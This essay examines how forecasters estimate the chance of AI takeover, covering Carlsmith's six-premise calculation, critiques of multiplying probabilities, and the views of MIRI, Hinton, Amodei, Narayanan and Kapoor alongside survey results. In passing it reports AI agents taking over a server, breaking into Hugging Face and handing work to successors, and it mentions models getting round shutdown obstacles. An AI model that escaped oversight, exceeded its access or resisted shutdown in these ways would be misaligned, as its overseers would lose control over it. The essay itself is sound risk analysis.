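Several routes can lead to the same disaster, so a forecaster also has to combine their chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six premises has a 50% chance given the ones before it, so the full chain has a 1.6% chance. Suppose there is also a second route, in which some owner is certain to connect a system to machinery, so the system doesn't need to escape or break in. The other four premises together have a 6.3% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is 1 − 0.984 × 0.938, or 7.7%. If they tend to end in disaster together, the combined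 chance is lower, but it can't fall below 6.3%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. The last two columns of the table come from simple arithmetic on his numbers.

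| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Alignment: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
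| Damage: some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: that loss ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without revising the separate premises.

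Doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the result. Raising the alignment premise from 40% to 80% would give about 10%, and lowering it to 10% would give 1.3%. Smaller changes to every premise can together have a larger effect. A careful person who assigns 61% to each of the six premises gets Carlsmith's 5%, while another who assigns 86% to each gets 40%. Carlsmith's own results ranged from about 1% to 40% with low and high inputs, and he says his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

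Carlsmith's calculation ends with humans permanently losing power, but an earlier step is AI systems seeking power and doing more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. His numbers imply a 13.5% chance of damage on that scale by 2070. He thinks people would more likely than not keep or regain control afterward.

The disempowerment premise covers much of what earlier sections examined separately. The systems would have to stay on hardware that people couldn't shut down, keep their access to machinery, maintain it and defeat the human response. If these are four separate steps, each needs a probability of about 80% to give Carlsmith's 40%. That seems high for maintenance, unless companies have already automated most factories and power grids. Lowering the maintenance step to 50% would reduce his final estimate from 5.1% to 3.3%.

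### When multiplying misleads

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Giving him a 50% chance at each stage put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won, which doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong. But a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

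Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Part of the problem is that people hesitate to call anything 99% likely. If a forecaster never gives a premise more than 80%, the combined probability is at most 11% for ten premises and about 1% for twenty, whatever the subject. The number of premises also depends partly on how the writer chooses to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, includes a separate precondition that AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are still in training.

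Carlsmith tried to check for this bias by reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his first result. But he deliberately made the numbers in the two versions consistent, so their agreement is only weak support. He also warns that guessing the probability of the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to go wrong.

Multiplying the premises' overall probabilities can greatly underestimate the chance that all of them are true if they share a cause. Very high capability, for instance, would help a system escape, break into machinery, run factories and outwit the people trying to stop it. Suppose, in an invented example, that AI has a 20% chance of becoming that capable, and that each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each premise then has a 26% chance overall,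 and multiplying the six together gives about 0.03%. The actual chance that all six are true is about 11%, assuming capability is the only thing that links them.

If AI has a 20% chance of becoming very capable, and each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true in that case and a 10% chance otherwise, then each premise has a 26% chance overall. Multiplying the six 26% chances together gives 0.03%, but this wrongly treats the premises as independent. If one premise is true, AI has probably become very capable, so the chance of the next rises to 65%, and if that is also true, the chance of the one after rises to 86%. The correct chance that all six are true is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.1⁶, or 10.6%, more than 300 times the 0.03% estimate.

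Carlsmith's formula allows for dependence between the premises because he estimates each probability assuming the earlier premises are true, although he warns that people may not fully adjust to those assumptions. The adjustment should be smaller where intelligence helps less, as in building a factory, since even a brilliant system would still need ore, electricity and time.

Forecaster Eli Lifland raises a related objection in his review of Carlsmith's work, *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that listing what must go wrong may push estimates too low, and that people should also ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state took five successes with an 80% chance each, people would fail 67% of the time. Both approaches describe the same future and should agree, so a forecaster who gets 5% from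 one and 67% from the other has little reason to trust either number.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, avoid these problems by not estimating a probability of extinction. They separate several pathways, including misaligned AI, human misuse and reckless competition, and ask which barriers would have to fail on each. They object to multiplying capability, autonomy and access in one formula for every pathway, because a person can misuse a system with very little autonomy. Their approach is probably better for finding weak safeguards, but a government deciding how much to spend on them still needs some idea of the odds.

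### Under-argued premises

The philosopher David Thorstad makes nearly the opposite complaint, that writers on existential risk accept premises without enough evidence. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assign probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. Thorstad's combined probability was less than one in a million, and that of Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was more than 75%.

Thorstad's best-known criticism is of the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He argues that hardware progress has slowed, that research produces less for the same effort, and that any method of improving AI will eventually meet physical limits. This is a serious objection to forecasts of a sudden takeover. It is less effective against Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. The weaker step in Carlsmith's argument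 is from "power would be useful to a system" to "the system will take power from everybody". The shutdown experiments show models getting round obstacles to a task, which is much less than taking power from everybody.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions more systematically. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research on 27 September 2024 and found 188 entries after removing duplicates from an initial 233. They kept 110 after checking the abstracts. At least two of the three researchers read each of these papers, and they dropped another 29, leaving 81. The right-hand column of the table is an assessment of whether the claim about unstoppable physical harm depends on each assumption.

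| Assumption in the papers | Does unstoppable physical harm require it? |
|---|---|
| AI competes with humans, and success in games and benchmarks shows general progress | No, but it requires particular abilities, such as long-term planning |
| AI will become conscious or sentient | No |
| Researchers can calculate when AI will escape control and how likely that is | No |
| Highly capable AI could emerge suddenly and then improve without stopping | Only if the argument depends on people having no time to respond |
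| AI develops without much constraint from chips, money, politics or infrastructure | Often, because these constraints could break several links in the chain |

The last assumption matters most for this subject. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the material and social conditions that AI depends on. A paper that leaves out power stations and chip factories leaves out some of the hardest steps towards physical harm.

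However, the review doesn't test whether any of the assumptions are false. It also uses phrases such as "a considerable proportion" to describe how common they are, without counting the papers that make each one. Because the search covered only journal databases, it would have missed most reports from research institutes and blogs, where much of this debate takes place. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not capture every scientific view.

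They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible scenarios that policymakers should prioritise. That goes further than their evidence, because they show that many published arguments are incomplete, not that the conclusions are false. Their suspicion of exact-looking probabilities is easier to accept. Carlsmith himself says that his numbers should be "held very lightly", and that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

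### What the main positions depend on

Yudkowsky and Soares give the bleakest of the well-known forecasts in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's *The Problem* makes a similar case. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. For six premises to give 90%, each would need a probability of more than 98%. MIRI would probably reply that most of the premises follow from building a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in every intellectual ability, so they are not independent.

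This position depends mainly on the premise that developers using anything like present methods can't give a superintelligence the right goals. MIRI compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but it left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well before junk food existed. Training could similarly leave an AI with goals that match what developers want only in familiar conditions. Carlsmith notes that people can control much of how they build AI, while chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. That control helps only if developers can also tell what goals a model has acquired, and MIRI argues that they can't.

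MIRI also expects AI to pass quickly from human level to superintelligence. It cites the board game Go, where programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one within about a year. But a Go program can play millions of practice games against itself, while an AI learning to run a chip factory would have to wait for real wafers to be made. Estimates of a takeover depend heavily on this pace. One commenter on *The Problem* thought a takeover would look a third as likely if people had three years to work on near-human AI before it became clearly superintelligent.

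Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, also doubts that people can stay in charge of something more intelligent than themselves. MIRI quotes him as saying he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the existential risk at more than 50%, but he has said he usually gives a lower figure because other experts he respects are less worried. His estimate depends on whether a less intelligent group can control a more intelligent one. He can point to few examples of this in nature, although no species in nature has designed its successor.

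In September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That figure covers misuse by terrorists and governments as well as rogue AI. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejected the view that training inevitably produces systems that seek power, but thought it could produce dangerous behaviour in unpredictable ways. His position depends on whether safety research can keep up with AI capabilities. In the essay he called even a substantial slowdown untenable and argued for research into how models work internally, transparency laws and limits on chip exports. By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in the view that careful developers can manage the danger.

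Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this way of thinking. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades as people reorganised their work. They argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, and that organisations will not give it much power until it has proved reliable in less important jobs. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

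Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion depends on how much access to machinery people give AI, and the evidence is mixed. Industrial operators have mostly kept language models away from pumps and turbines, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Amazon's engineers gave a coding agent permission to change a live system, and OpenAI restarted its tests days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. People can be careless with access even when nothing forces them to hurry. An agent can also break into systems whose owners never gave it access.

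RAND's Michael Vermeer thinks an AI would find it very hard to cause human extinction. His view depends mainly on two premises, one about the scale of damage and one about whether an AI could survive without people to maintain it. MIRI could accept all his figures for warheads and gases and still disagree, because it expects a superintelligence to invent methods that nobody has thought of. This makes MIRI's claim hard to refute by listing known methods, but it also means that MIRI has to rely on a general argument about intelligence instead of showing how each physical step would work.

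### Official assessments and surveys

People from several of these camps worked on the International AI Safety Report 2026. Kapoor was in its writing group, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They note that experts disagree about which capabilities would be enough to cause it.

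Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. A system would have to combine several of these abilities over a long period in the real world, and the models they reviewed usually failed in basic ways or got caught. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face. They coordinated for days and passed their work on to successors, so the finding that agents can't sustain a long task now looks out of date. The broader conclusion still holds for that incident, because the agents never showed that they could keep running outside OpenAI's hardware.

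Survey estimates depend heavily on the question asked. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) debated their estimates for months.

| Question | Who answered, and when | Median answer |
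|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment? | About 1,300 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 5% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause that outcome? | About 660 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 10% |
| Will AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years? | About 660 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 5% |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% |
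| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 0.4% |
| Will AI kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100? | AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 12% |
| Will AI kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100? | Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | 2% |

The first two rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different researchers answered the two questions, and the median was twice as high among those asked about "inability to control". That wording may have made the danger easier to imagine, as a detailed story often does.

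Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and her colleagues contacted took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't. People who know how to build a model aren't necessarily experts on power grids, pandemics or government. The figures are also medians, so they don't show how many people gave very low or very high answers. If half of a group says 0.1% and half says 50%, the median can be almost anything in between.

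In the tournament, AI experts considered mass death four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters considered it more than five times as likely. This fits RAND's view that the last survivors would be the hardest to kill. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. All these estimates predate the 2026 incidents, and the forecasters might answer differently now. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, and it is uncertain how well their skill carries over to events that could be decades away.
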